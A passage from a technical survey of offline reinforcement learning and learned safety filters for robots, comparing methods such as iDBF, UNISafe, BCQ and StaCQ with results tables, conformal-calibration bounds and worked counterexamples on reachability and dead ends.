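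Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations. In one, a robot heads straight for a goal in a room with a square obstacle. In the other, a car drives straight ahead at 3.5 m/s in a corridor with four right-angle turns. They compared the iDBF with two alternatives, a density constraint on the action and a limit on disagreement within an ensemble of dynamics models. The table shows each alternative at the threshold with the fewest collisions. Intervention is the sum of the squared changes the filter makes to the proposed actions.

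| Filter | Robot: time in collision | Robot: intervention | Car: time in collision | Car: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| iDBF | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Action density | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Ensemble | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

For the robot, the time in collision includes time outside the room. The iDBF did best, although the density filter had access to the true state. But both alternatives chose from 200 random actions and executed the original proposal when none passed, so some of their collisions may come from this rule and not from the score. The robot task also suits the generated labels. Its recorded actions are random, except that Castañeda and colleagues discarded trajectories with collisions or exits from the room, so actions are rare mainly where they lead to one of these. The comparison did not include an LDM.

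Castañeda and colleagues do not claim to guarantee invariance. Training encourages the barrier condition at only a finite set of points, so a state inside the learned boundary may have no acceptable action.

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, use recordings of both safe and unsafe behaviour. To keep B low at unfamiliar states, they add a penalty adapted from CQL,

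τ log Σ exp(B(x')/τ),

summed over the predicted next states x' for randomly sampled actions. This pushes the highest value down most. They report that their filter was better than existing methods, including the iDBF, at avoiding unsafe and unfamiliar states in four simulated environments.

### Reachability with an uncertainty score

A filter that learns only from safe recordings cannot distinguish harmless unfamiliar states from dangerous ones. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats known failures and unfamiliar transitions as separate reasons to intervene. Its method, UNISafe, uses a world model, a network that encodes images into a latent state z and predicts the next latent state from z and an action. The recordings may include failures, and a classifier l(z) learns to output negative values for those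 failure states.

The world model can be badly wrong about failures that nobody recorded. In one example, a simulated car drives into a region the data do not cover, and the model predicts that the car jumps to a safe place elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions would let the car enter that region.

To detect this, Seo and colleagues train an ensemble of five or ten networks, each of which predicts the next latent state as a Gaussian distribution. The score u is the entropy of the mixture of these distributions minus their average entropy. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means d apart, the version of entropy that they use gives

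u = −log[(1 + e^(−d²/(4σ²)))/2].

The score is 0 when the means agree, however large σ is, so noise that all the networks predict alike doesn't count as unfamiliarity. The score is 0.38 when the means are 2σ apart and approaches log 2 = 0.69 as the distance grows. It measures the unfamiliarity of the pair (z, a) rather than of the predicted next state, because the model tends to place even wild predictions among familiar latent states.

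The safety margin combines both dangers:

m = min{l(z), κ(ε − u)},

where u is the score of the transition into z, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scale factor. The margin is negative at known failures and after any transition that scores above ε. Reinforcement learning on trajectories imagined by the world model then estimates the value

V(z) = (1 − γ)m + γ min{m, max over a of V(z')}.

This discount is gentler than the one in the learned LDM, since a system at rest keeps its margin unchanged. However, it can still class a state as safe when failure is unavoidable but distant. A state with margin 1 that must reach a permanent margin of −1 after t steps has V = 1 − 2γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, this value is positive when the failure is 7 or more steps away. Seo and colleagues raise γ to 0.9999 during training, which increases that threshold to about 6,900 steps.

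The filter accepts an action if the predicted next state has V above a small threshold. Otherwise, it executes a fallback action chosen for its high V. In an extended version, the system halts and requests human help if the fallback action scores above ε.

Seo and colleagues tested the value function on a simulated car with three state variables, for which they could compute the exact safe set. The data contained 1,000 expert trajectories and 50 random ones. A filter that used only known failures classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting states, the first filter's fallback policy kept the car safe in 63% of runs and UNISafe's in 82%. Over all the safe starting states they tried, the rates were 98% and 97%, so the benefit was concentrated near the boundary of the safe set. With 500 random trajectories in the data, the two filters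 were equally accurate, presumably because the data then covered the failures well. Leaving the map was safe but unfamiliar, so they switched off the penalty there using the car's true position, which an offline filter would lack.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without letting the top one fall. The results cover 1,000 starting conditions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
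|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe with a density score | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| UNISafe with prediction variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The density score came from a neural spline flow, the same kind of network that Kang and colleagues use for the LDM. On the car, with no failures in the data, its fallback policy was safe in 77% of runs, against 97% for the ensemble score. This suggests that density is a weak measure of unfamiliarity in a learned latent space, although the experiment did not test the LDM itself. Conservative penalties also did poorly as a substitute for the score, with the block task failing in 33% and 41% of runs under two versions of the CQL penalty.

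Seo and colleagues had a real robot arm replay the actions from 50 recorded Jenga runs in which the tower collapsed. The tower still collapsed in 82% of replays with the failure-only filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

### What the calibrated threshold covers

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration, which chooses a threshold from held-out data to bound an error rate. For each of 100 held-out trajectories in the block task, they find the score that at most 5% of its transitions exceed. They use the 96th smallest of these 100 scores as ε. If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution, then with probability at least 95%, at least 95% of its transitions score no higher than ε.

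This guarantee bounds false alarms on familiar data, but not how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses. A score with the same value everywhere would satisfy the guarantee, but the filter would never flag anything. Seo and colleagues argue that a transition scoring above ε is reliably unfamiliar because familiar ones rarely score that high, but the reliability of a flag also depends on how common unfamiliar transitions are. If 1% of transitions are unfamiliar and the filter flags all of them along with 5% of the rest, only about one alarm in six is genuine.

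The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For Jenga, with a 90% target and 30 calibration trajectories, there is about a 4% chance that fewer than 80% of new trajectories meet the condition.

The guarantee covers whole trajectories, but only those of the policies that collected the data. When the filter overrides an action, it produces a trajectory that those policies might never have produced. Tabbara and Sibai point out that every filter changes the distribution of states in this way. The usual remedy is to run the filter, label the new trajectories and retrain, repeating until the distribution settles, which is impossible with a fixed dataset. Seo and colleagues therefore claim statistical assurance only for the detector, not for the filtered system.

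Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, bound the probability of the more dangerous error. They calibrate the filter on n held-out hazards, which are transitions after which a fixed backup policy fails to recover. The threshold τ is the k-th smallest hazard score, where k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋, and the filter refuses any action that scores τ or higher. A new hazard then passes with probability at most δ if it is exchangeable with the calibration hazards (roughly, drawn in the same way). If the backup policy also takes every recoverable state to another recoverable state, the filtered system leaves the recoverable set in one step with probability at most δ.

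Adding up the one-step bounds over T steps gives a total risk bound of Tδ. At δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 after 20 steps and guarantees nothing. Keeping the total risk over 100 steps to 5% would require δ = 0.0005 and at least 1,999 calibration hazards. The hazards met under the filter would also have to resemble the calibration hazards at every step. Labeling a hazard requires knowing how the backup policy would have performed after the recorded action, and a fixed dataset rarely contains this information.

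### One forbidden set or many density levels

An LDM works for every density level c, so a user can change the threshold without retraining. UNISafe needs a new value function for each new ε because its margin is the minimum of ε − u and l(z). If the margin were ε − u alone and there were no discount, changing ε would only shift the value by a constant.

The filter has to learn the two dangers together, in a single value function. Suppose a road forks, and the left branch is familiar but ends in a crash, while the right branch avoids the crash but is unfamiliar. At the fork, the car can avoid either a crash or unfamiliar states, but not both. Two separate value functions would each classify the fork as safe, whereas the combined one correctly classifies it as unsafe.

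For known failures, *AnySafe* (2025) adds some flexibility by letting the user choose an image at run time to specify what the safety filter should forbid. It trains the latent safety filter on many possible forbidden situations, each given by an image from the dataset.

An LDM is more flexible about density levels but does not distinguish failures from other states. In the Jenga data, 90 of 720 recordings end with a collapsed tower. An LDM fitted to all 720 could treat a collapsed tower as a familiar state to stay in, unless someone labels it as low-density, as Kang and colleagues did with terminations. Using only safe demonstrations avoids this problem, but an iDBF trained on them also forbids every harmless state that the demonstrator never visited. UNISafe can learn about hazards from a mix of safe and failed attempts, but it needs failure labels.

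### Predictions that drift back to the data

UNISafe learns V from imagined trajectories, so the score has to rise when an imagined trajectory leaves the data. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examine whether this happens in recurrent state-space models, the type of world model UNISafe uses. They trained models on four simulated control tasks and followed the predictions for 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar states. A comparison model that works directly with physical states became unstable from unfamiliar starts, and its ensemble disagreed strongly. The recurrent state-space models instead tended to drift towards well-covered regions, so the disagreement fell even as the predictions moved further from reality. Berger and colleagues treat the plots of this drift as qualitative evidence.

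UNISafe has some protection against this because V depends on the worst margin along the trajectory. A single score above ε as the trajectory leaves familiar states is enough to mark it unsafe, even if the later predictions look familiar. Berger and colleagues find that disagreement captures uncertainty about single steps. The protection can fail when the trajectory departs gradually and every step scores below ε. The model may then predict a return to familiar states that doesn't happen in reality.

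The iDBF extrapolates less, since it generates unfamiliar states with one-step predictions. But it makes these predictions for rare actions, where its dynamics model has the least data. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) reduces this problem by training the dynamics model on suboptimal runs as well as expert demonstrations, so that the model has data from outside the expert region. Only the expert demonstrations define what is familiar. The method uses the model's predictions to steer future latent states back towards the expert data.

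### When the score stays low

An ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) adds a slippery region to a simulated car task, where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in the 1,500 recorded trajectories. UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The ensemble members had all learned from the same data, and a score computed from z and a cannot react to a change that appears in neither. ACoFi, a filter that adjusts its threshold when its value estimates are inconsistent, also failed because the estimates remained consistent with the wrong model.

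Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between each predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next image. The filter considers all latent states within some radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest V among them. The radius grows after large errors and shrinks after small ones, up to a maximum set by conformal calibration. For the settings in their simulated arm task, their theorem states that, with probability at least 95%, the error exceeds the radius in at most

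0.3 + 17/T

of the T steps. For a 100-step run this allows 47% of the steps, and a single one may be enough for an accident. The theorem also assumes that the filtered trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration ones. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that this can fail if the calibration set contains no recovery actions.

In practice the method did better than the bound suggests. When Cao and Bansal replayed recorded failures on a real arm with outdated camera images, the method prevented at least twice as many as any other filter they tested. In the simulated arm task with altered timing or delayed images, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often left the task unfinished because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and handed control to the fallback policy. That policy failed to bring the arm back, so the robot stalled.

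### Latent states that merge safe and unsafe situations

If the encoder gives a safe and an unsafe situation the same latent state, a filter that uses only the latent state and the action must make the same decision about an action in both. Mootz and colleagues measure how much unnecessary caution this causes. They divide the space of latent states and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse at least this share of the safe transitions. Conformal calibration can't lower this minimum, because it only moves the filter's threshold.

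A visual navigation experiment compared three ways of using the safety labels: training a classifier on an existing world model, training the world model itself, and training a separate encoder for the filter. At the same conformal level, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, blocked the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. Even a separate encoder can recover only what the camera shows. Likewise, if the encoder ignores a new object in the scene, the latent state looks familiar, and an unfamiliarity score computed from it cannot flag the object.

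## Restricting a policy to recorded states it can reach

A safety filter corrects a controller while it runs. A learner can also be kept within its data during training, by looking for the most rewarding behaviour among the options its dataset supports. The strictest version allows only recorded state-action pairs. A looser version allows any action that leads to a recorded state, even if the action itself was not recorded.

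### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the discounted sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each update moves the estimate towards r + γ max over a' of Q(s', a'). With a fixed dataset, this maximum includes actions that were never recorded at s', and no later experience corrects their values. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting errors in Q extrapolation error. On a simulated hopper, they trained two copies of one algorithm on the same stream of experience, but only one copy chose the actions. The other copy did much worse in every trial.

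Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQL), takes the maximum over recorded actions only:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max over a' with (s', a') in the dataset of Q(s', a')],

where α is the learning rate. A policy is batch-constrained if it takes only recorded actions in every state it visits. In a finite deterministic system, a single record shows where a pair leads, so the dataset describes every recorded pair exactly. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the dataset then gives the correct value of a policy, whatever the rewards, if and only if the policy is batch-constrained.

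A batch-constrained policy takes only actions recorded in the dataset for the states it reaches. To guarantee that such a policy exists, *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* requires a coherent dataset, in which every recorded next state is either terminal or has a recorded action of its own. If the dynamics are also deterministic and the updates are repeated indefinitely, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQL) converges to the best batch-constrained policy.

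"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" concludes that batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQL) matches or beats any behaviour policy from every recorded state. This holds only if the dataset contains every action that the behaviour policy might take. Suppose the behaviour policy picks with equal probability between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, and the dataset contains only the second. BCQL then earns 0, while the behaviour policy earns 0.5 on average.

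When states are continuous, a recorded state almost never recurs, so the strict rule leaves one action per state and the learner can only imitate. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* calls this rule the sample constraint and identifies its main weakness as an inability to generalise beyond the dataset. The deep-learning version, BCQ, therefore uses a generative network to propose several actions similar to those recorded in similar states. A second network adjusts each proposal within a small range, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ also trains two value networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which tends to discourage actions that lead to unfamiliar states but does not bound how far the system can drift.

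In the experiments, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task. One dataset held 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, with noise added to its other actions, and BCQ did much better than this demonstrator.

### Coherence as control invariance

Coherence guarantees more than the existence of a policy. If no state is terminal, a finite deterministic dataset is coherent exactly when its set of recorded pairs is state-action control-invariant:

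- If every recorded next state has a recorded action, the controller can take that action, arrive at another recorded next state and continue in the same way forever.
- If some recorded next state has no recorded action, the system leaves the recorded pairs as soon as it acts there.

Terminal states count as states where the system may stay, so a coherent dataset is one whose whole support is invariant. The maximal LDM is therefore finite at every recorded state-action pair.

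Fujimoto and colleagues remark that data collected in trajectories satisfy the condition trivially. This is true except possibly at the last state of a trajectory, because each earlier next state is the starting point of the next transition. If the task ended at the last state, that state is terminal and the condition still holds. If the recording merely stopped, the last state has no recorded action, and the dataset is coherent only if another transition starts there.

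An incoherent dataset may still contain an invariant part. The usual procedure for invariant sets finds it by repeatedly deleting every state-action pair whose next state is nonterminal and has no recorded actions left. Suppose state x has two recorded actions, "stay", which returns to x, and "go", which leads to a nonterminal state with no recorded actions. Deleting (x, go) leaves (x, stay), which the system can repeat forever.

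If the recordings are cut off and never loop, the maximal LDM is infinite everywhere, and this procedure accordingly deletes every pair. Take a single recording x₁ → x₂ → x₃ → x₄. The procedure first deletes the transition into x₄, because x₄ has no recorded action. That leaves x₃ without an action, so it deletes the transition into x₃, and then the one into x₂. The same happens with any number of recordings, even if they cross, as long as they form no loop. A thousand recordings of a thousand steps each contain a million transitions, yet the invariant set can still be empty. Declaring the final states terminal formally restores coherence, but the system still has to do something when it reaches them.

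### Values over pairs of states

In *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2025) still require the system to stay among recorded states but let it take unrecorded actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that BCQ cannot discover an optimal action that the behaviour policy never takes, however large the dataset. A state-constrained learner can discover such an action if the action leads to a recorded state.

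The central definition is one-step reachability. A state s' is one-step reachable from s if some action takes the system from s to s'. Because the dynamics are deterministic, the learner can attach values to pairs of states instead of state-action pairs. Q(s, s') is the discounted reward for moving from s to s' and acting optimally afterwards, so two actions with the same result share one value. State-constrained Q-learning (SCQL) uses the update

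Q(s, s') ← (1 − α)Q(s, s') + α[r(s, s') + γ max over s'' of Q(s', s'')],

where s'' ranges over the recorded states that are one-step reachable from s'. The policy moves to the reachable recorded state with the highest value, and an inverse dynamics model supplies the action that gets it there.

Hepburn and colleagues assume that the environment is deterministic (A1), that rewards are bounded (A2), that the initial values are finite (A3) and that the discount factor is at least 0 and below 1 (A4). Their analysis uses a state-constrained Markov decision process (MDP), a version of the system that allows a move from s to s' whenever both states are in the dataset and s' is one-step reachable from s. It allows many moves that nobody recorded. The main results are:

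- Theorem 3.4: if the learner keeps updating every reachable pair of recorded states, its values converge to the optimal values of the state-constrained MDP.
- Theorem 3.5: if the dataset contains every state of the system, these are the optimal values of the true system.
- Theorem 3.6: the resulting policy is the best one that moves only between recorded states.
- Theorem 3.7: from every recorded state, the value of the SCQL policy is at least that of the BCQL policy.

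The values converge for the same reason as the discounted LDM updates: each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Theorem 3.7 holds because every recorded transition between recorded states is also a reachable pair. SCQL can therefore use every transition that BCQL can, and adding options cannot lower a maximum. If every reachable pair is recorded, the two updates are identical.

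### What the smaller dataset leaves out

According to Hepburn and colleagues, the batch-constrained approach needs at least |S| × |A| transitions to guarantee an optimal policy, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The state-constrained approach needs only |S|. In an open 10 by 10 grid with four moves, the batch-constrained approach therefore needs at least 400 transitions, and the state-constrained approach needs 100.

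The larger figure applies when nobody knows which actions are good. BCQL would also find an optimal policy from a dataset with one optimal action for each state, but collecting that dataset requires already knowing the optimal actions. SCQL requires each state to appear in the data, with any action.

In return, SCQL needs information that the dataset may not contain. Determining which recorded states are reachable from s requires the effects of actions that nobody tried there, and SCQL also needs the reward r(s, s') for moves that nobody made. With exact reachability and exact rewards, SCQL amounts to planning in a known system restricted to the recorded states. SCQL does save data when the designer already has this knowledge, as in a grid. Otherwise, the learner has to extrapolate to unrecorded actions, which BCQL was designed to avoid.

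### The maze

Hepburn and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze on a 10 by 10 grid. Each move costs 0.1, reaching a star earns 10, and γ is 0.99. The dataset consists of four trajectories that cover 57 different cells, and very few of them have more than one recorded action. Under the reachability rule, a cell can reach its four neighbours, including any that are walls. No trajectory entered a wall, so the restriction to recorded states excludes wall cells.

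SCQL finds a route to the star from all 57 cells, while BCQL finds one from only 11, no better than imitating the recorded moves. BCQL can switch from one trajectory to another only at a cell that both of them visit, whereas SCQL can also switch by stepping to a neighbouring cell.

The values follow directly from the rewards. If the star is k moves away along the best route, the value of a cell is

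20 × 0.99^(k−1) − 10.

This gives a value of 10 to a cell one move from the star, 9.8 at two moves and 6.5 at 20 moves. Suppose one recording follows a corridor towards the star and another follows a neighbouring corridor but stops in a corner. Under BCQL, the value of a cell in the second corridor can only come from the corner. Under SCQL, if the neighbouring cell in the first corridor is 20 moves from the star, stepping across to it is worth −0.1 + 0.99 × 6.5, or about 6.4.

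SCQL's advantage over BCQL in this comparison comes from information as well as method. SCQL is given the neighbour rule, and BCQL is not. The rule fully describes how the agent moves apart from the walls, and the dataset shows which cells are open. A planner with the same rule could presumably find these routes too, so the maze result is stronger evidence for the value of knowing reachability than for the merits of one learning algorithm.

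### One-step reachability and reachability analysis

Brahmanage and Kumar's *Beyond Hard Constraints* describes reachability analysis for safety as computing a forward-invariant set of safe state-action pairs in advance. SCQL's definition concerns a single transition, so every step of a path can satisfy it even if the path ends badly.

In the earlier system s' = 2s + a, for example, this restriction allows the move from 1.5 to 2, although the system must then leave the data. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis and an LDM both rule out 1.5 from the start.

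Recorded states are control-invariant only if, from each one, some action leads to a recorded state. This requirement is weaker than coherence because the final state of a cut-off recording can satisfy it with any action that leads to any recorded state. In the maze, every recorded cell satisfies it because the agent can always turn back. Many physical systems can't be reversed this way. For example, a falling hopper cannot return to the posture it had a moment earlier.

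### A thin wall and a dead end

The neighbour rule works in the maze because the walls fill whole cells. Suppose instead that a thin wall separates two recorded cells, with the star in one of them. The cells are neighbours, so the rule treats each as reachable from the other. SCQL gives the move through the wall a value of 10 and chooses it over a recorded detour of 20 moves, which has a value of 6.5. The agent walks into the wall, stays where it is and tries again. If every attempt gives a reward of −0.1, the total is −10. BCQL does better than SCQL because it takes the detour.

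This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.7, because the theorem assumes true reachability and two cells separated by a wall are not reachable from one another. But the dataset may contain nothing that reveals the mistake. The lack of a recorded move through the wall isn't evidence that the move is impossible, because the method is meant to find moves that nobody recorded. A record of the agent bumping into the wall would help if the designer's rule took it into account.

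A dead end causes trouble even if reachability is exact. Change the maze so that the star ends the run but earns nothing, and the rewards are all costs. Suppose that a recorded route leads from cell A to the star in five moves. Another recording stops on a ledge next to A, from which every move drops the agent into an unrecorded pit with no exit. No recorded state is reachable from the ledge, so SCQL has nothing to update there and the ledge keeps its initial value. If that is 0, then the two options at A look like this:

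| Move from A | Learned value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Along the recorded route to the star | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| Onto the ledge | −0.10 | −10 |

SCQL steps onto the ledge. If the dataset doesn't include the move from A to the ledge, BCQL takes the route to the star and does better than SCQL.

All four assumptions hold in this example, so the inequality in Theorem 3.7 is correct for values in the state-constrained MDP, where reaching the ledge brings no further penalty. It does not always hold for the reward the policy actually collects. Hepburn and colleagues adapt the theorems for BCQL but omit the coherence condition, which would have excluded the example by requiring a recorded action on the ledge. Removing states with no recorded action doesn't always help, because the state before the ledge may then become the dead end.

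Another reason the original maze avoids the problem is that the shortest route to the star always has a value above the initial 0. A route has a positive value if it takes 69 moves or fewer, and with 57 recorded cells the shortest route can't take more than 56.

One fix is to start every value at the worst possible discounted total. With a cost of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, this is −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10, which is also the true value of the ledge. Assumption A3 permits any finite starting values, so the convergence theorems still apply. With these starting values, the policy avoids dead ends unless its alternatives are about as bad.

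A low starting value discourages dead ends but does not forbid them. A designer who wants the system to stay within the data forever can repeatedly delete recorded states from which no remaining recorded state is reachable, until there are none left to delete, and then run SCQL on the rest. Every move then leads to a state that has another permitted move. Without this step, SCQL finds the most valuable policy among recorded states under true reachability, but does not ensure that the policy can remain among them.

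### StaCQ and estimated reachability

For robots, no simple rule says which states are reachable. StaCQ, the deep-learning version of SCQL, estimates reachability with two networks that learn from the recorded transitions. The forward model f predicts the next state from a state and an action. The inverse model I predicts the action that leads from one state to another. StaCQ classes a recorded state ŝ as reachable from s if the inverse model's action would, according to the forward model, bring the system close enough to ŝ:

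‖f(s, I(s, ŝ)) − ŝ‖ ≤ ε.

Hepburn and colleagues divide the error in each coordinate by the range of next states that random actions can produce from s. The norm is the largest of these scaled errors, and they set ε = 0.1, so the prediction must be within 10% of the range in every coordinate. Comparing all pairs of recorded states would take too long, so they first discard the candidates outside the range and test only the rest.

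The test checks whether the inverse and forward models agree. If no recording shows the robot touching a thin wall, the inverse model may output "walk straight ahead" and the forward model may predict that this works. The pair of states then passes, just as it does under the neighbour rule. StaCQ averages the predictions of seven forward models and three inverse models. Averaging reduces random errors but discards the models' disagreement, which could have served as a warning, as it does in UNISafe.

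Even with exact models, the tolerance can make unreachable states appear reachable. Suppose that a single action a, between −1 and 1, adds a to both coordinates of the state, so the difference between them can never change. Each coordinate has a range of 2, so the test tolerates an error of 0.2. A recorded state that is 0.2 higher in one coordinate and 0.2 lower in the other passes, and the test suggests a = 0 as the action. If the data contain suitable states, the difference appears to change by 0.4 in one step and by 4 in ten.

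After fitting the models, StaCQ trains a critic Q(s, s') and an actor π(s). A reward network estimates r(s, ŝ) for moves that nobody recorded. For each recorded state s and each state ŝ classed as reachable from it, the critic's target is

r(s, ŝ) + γQ'(ŝ, f(ŝ, π'(ŝ))),

where Q' and π' are slowly updated copies of the critic and actor. The actor minimises

−λQ(s, f(s, π(s))) + ‖f(s, π(s)) − ŝ*‖²,

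where ŝ* is the reachable recorded state with the highest value. The first term rewards actions whose predicted result has a high value, and the second pulls that result towards ŝ*.

SCQL forbids moves to unrecorded states, whereas StaCQ only penalises them, and a larger λ weakens the penalty. StaCQ's critic target also depends on a predicted state that might not be in the dataset. As a precaution, StaCQ uses the lowest of four critics' values. It also adds noise to the actor's actions during training so that the policy does not exploit errors in the forward model. Nothing in StaCQ checks the policy while it runs, so the theorems do not apply to it.

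### Results on robot benchmarks

Hepburn and colleagues test StaCQ on D4RL, a benchmark of offline datasets for simulated robots. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The locomotion tasks use a hopper, a two-legged walker and a two-legged "half-cheetah". In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. The table gives averages of the published scores, leaving out the locomotion datasets collected by random policies.

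| Method | Approach | Locomotion, 9 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | imitates the recorded actions | 48.0 | 19.8 |
| BCQ | proposes actions similar to recorded ones | 66.9 | 19.0 |
| TD3+BC | adds a penalty for departing from recorded actions | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| IQL | learns values without evaluating unrecorded actions | 77.0 | 63.0 |
| RAMBO | trains on predictions from a pessimistic model | 83.7 | 11.2 |
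| StaCQ | aims for reachable recorded states | 90.3 | 53.3 |

StaCQ has the best average on locomotion, although RAMBO does better on two of the three half-cheetah datasets. On AntMaze, StaCQ comes second to IQL, and its scores vary widely between random seeds. In a medium-sized maze, for example, it averages 47.2 with a standard deviation of 27.1.

Hepburn and colleagues suggest that IQL handles sparse rewards better, and note that AntMaze is difficult for methods that use dynamics models. False connections between states on opposite sides of a wall are another possible cause, though a single step would have to span the wall. *QHyer* (2026) plots routes through the medium maze and marks in black any stretch where the robot passes through a wall. Neither IQL's route nor the route of the paper's own method has any black stretches. A similar plot for StaCQ would show whether this error occurs.

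*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* gives a newer comparison that does not include StaCQ. Two diffusion-based methods lead that comparison on AntMaze, which the paper attributes to the need for long-range planning under sparse rewards. StaCQ's claim to state-of-the-art performance is therefore based on comparison with older methods.

StaCQ's weight λ differed between robots, whereas TD3+BC used one setting for everything. Hepburn and colleagues repeated the locomotion comparison with equal tuning. Over the same nine datasets, the averages were:

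| Tuning | TD3+BC | StaCQ |
|---|---|---|
| One setting for all robots | 75.3 | 85.6 |
| One setting per robot, four critics each | 76.7 | 90.3 |

The advantage remains, but it varies by dataset. With tuning for each robot, two of the three hopper datasets account for 62% of the difference in total score. On the walker data that mix medium-quality and expert runs, the difference is under 6 points.

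A variant of StaCQ evaluates only recorded moves one step beyond a reachable state, so it doesn't need values for pairs of states that never occur together in the data. The variant averages 84.2 on locomotion and 30.6 on AntMaze, but it also uses one critic instead of four, so the cause of the lower scores is uncertain.

### Changing the reachability threshold

The test that best isolates the contribution of reachability varies ε on two walker datasets. One contains medium-quality runs, and the other adds expert runs. With the largest-coordinate norm, the average scores are:

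| ε | Medium | Medium and expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82.6 | 115.7 |
| 0.05 | 92.6 | 114.2 |
| 0.1 | 92.2 | 116.2 |
| 0.5 | 91.4 | 6.7 |

At ε = 0.01 on the medium dataset, the test finds no reachable states other than the recorded next states. StaCQ then works much like TD3+BC and scores close to its 83.7. Raising ε to 0.05 adds 10 points, so the gain on this dataset seems to come from the extra connections. On the second dataset, ε makes little difference up to 0.1, perhaps because the expert runs already provide good actions to follow.

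At ε = 0.5, the score on the second dataset falls from about 116 to 7. Hepburn and colleagues explain that StaCQ then treats too many unreachable states as reachable. The medium dataset plausibly avoids this drop because it contains no expert states. If StaCQ wrongly classifies an expert posture as one step away from a stumbling one, the expert posture's high value makes it the target, and StaCQ keeps training the actor toward a state it cannot reach in one step.

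Hepburn and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 because it gave the most reliable scores in the simulator. A user with only offline data would have to choose ε from the models' errors on held-out transitions. Those errors are measured on recorded actions, but the extra connections depend on unrecorded ones.

The experiments also measure only reward, not how far the robots were from the nearest recorded state or whether they stayed near recorded states for the whole run. Good scores are evidence that aiming for reachable states helps a policy improve on its data, but not that the policy stays near recorded states.

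### Longer connections

Hepburn and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only deterministic systems and better dynamics models could improve the estimates. They also propose extending reachability to several steps. A recorded state s₂ is two-step reachable from s if two successive actions lead to it, even if the state in between is unrecorded. In another 10 by 10 maze, with sparser data, SCQL cannot find the star from some recorded cells. A hypothetical two-step version, given perfect knowledge of the maze, can cross the gaps in the data.

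With two-step connections, staying near the data only requires the policy to return to a recorded state after every second action, so it may be outside the recorded states in between. If the policy relies on a learned model, the model has to predict transitions through states that the data do not cover, and its errors accumulate until the policy returns to a recorded state. Hepburn and colleagues leave a practical version of this approach to future work.

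Research on stitching, which combines parts of different recordings, has addressed longer connections in several ways. Methods that learn to reach arbitrary goals commonly pair recorded states with goals drawn at random from the dataset. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) points out that most of these goals can be unreachable from the states they are paired with. For example, if three recordings branch from one starting state, a state on one branch may lead only to later states on that branch. The paper's method therefore gives more weight to goals that appear reachable.

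*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects segments of recordings in a graph, using learned representations of how far apart states are in time. Hepburn and colleagues had suggested graphs as a way to estimate reachability without a dynamics model. *ASTRO* (2025) does use a dynamics model, to check the trajectories that a diffusion model fills in between recorded segments. The deviation of simulated rollouts guides the diffusion model towards trajectories the system can follow.

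Another extension drops recorded actions altogether. Hepburn and colleagues mention video as a source of data that shows states but not the actions between them. *Action-Free Offline-to-Online RL via Discretised State Policies* (2026) learns from such datasets and constrains the transitions between states instead of the actions. The policy outputs a desired next state, which is useless if no action leads to it, however valuable the state looks. The paper treats this need for reachability as a central difficulty.

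*NEEDLEWORK* (2026) applies multi-step reachability to robot recordings that include images. Given a starting observation and a target observation from the dataset, an inverse dynamics model proposes several action sequences that might connect them. The method verifies the connections offline and adds the new action sequences to the training data, without generating the images in between. A policy then learns by imitation from the extended dataset. The policy is fast because it does not search for connections or verify them while it runs, but this also means that no later test can catch a false connection that passed the offline check.

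## Guarantees from bounded dynamics and from replayed trajectories

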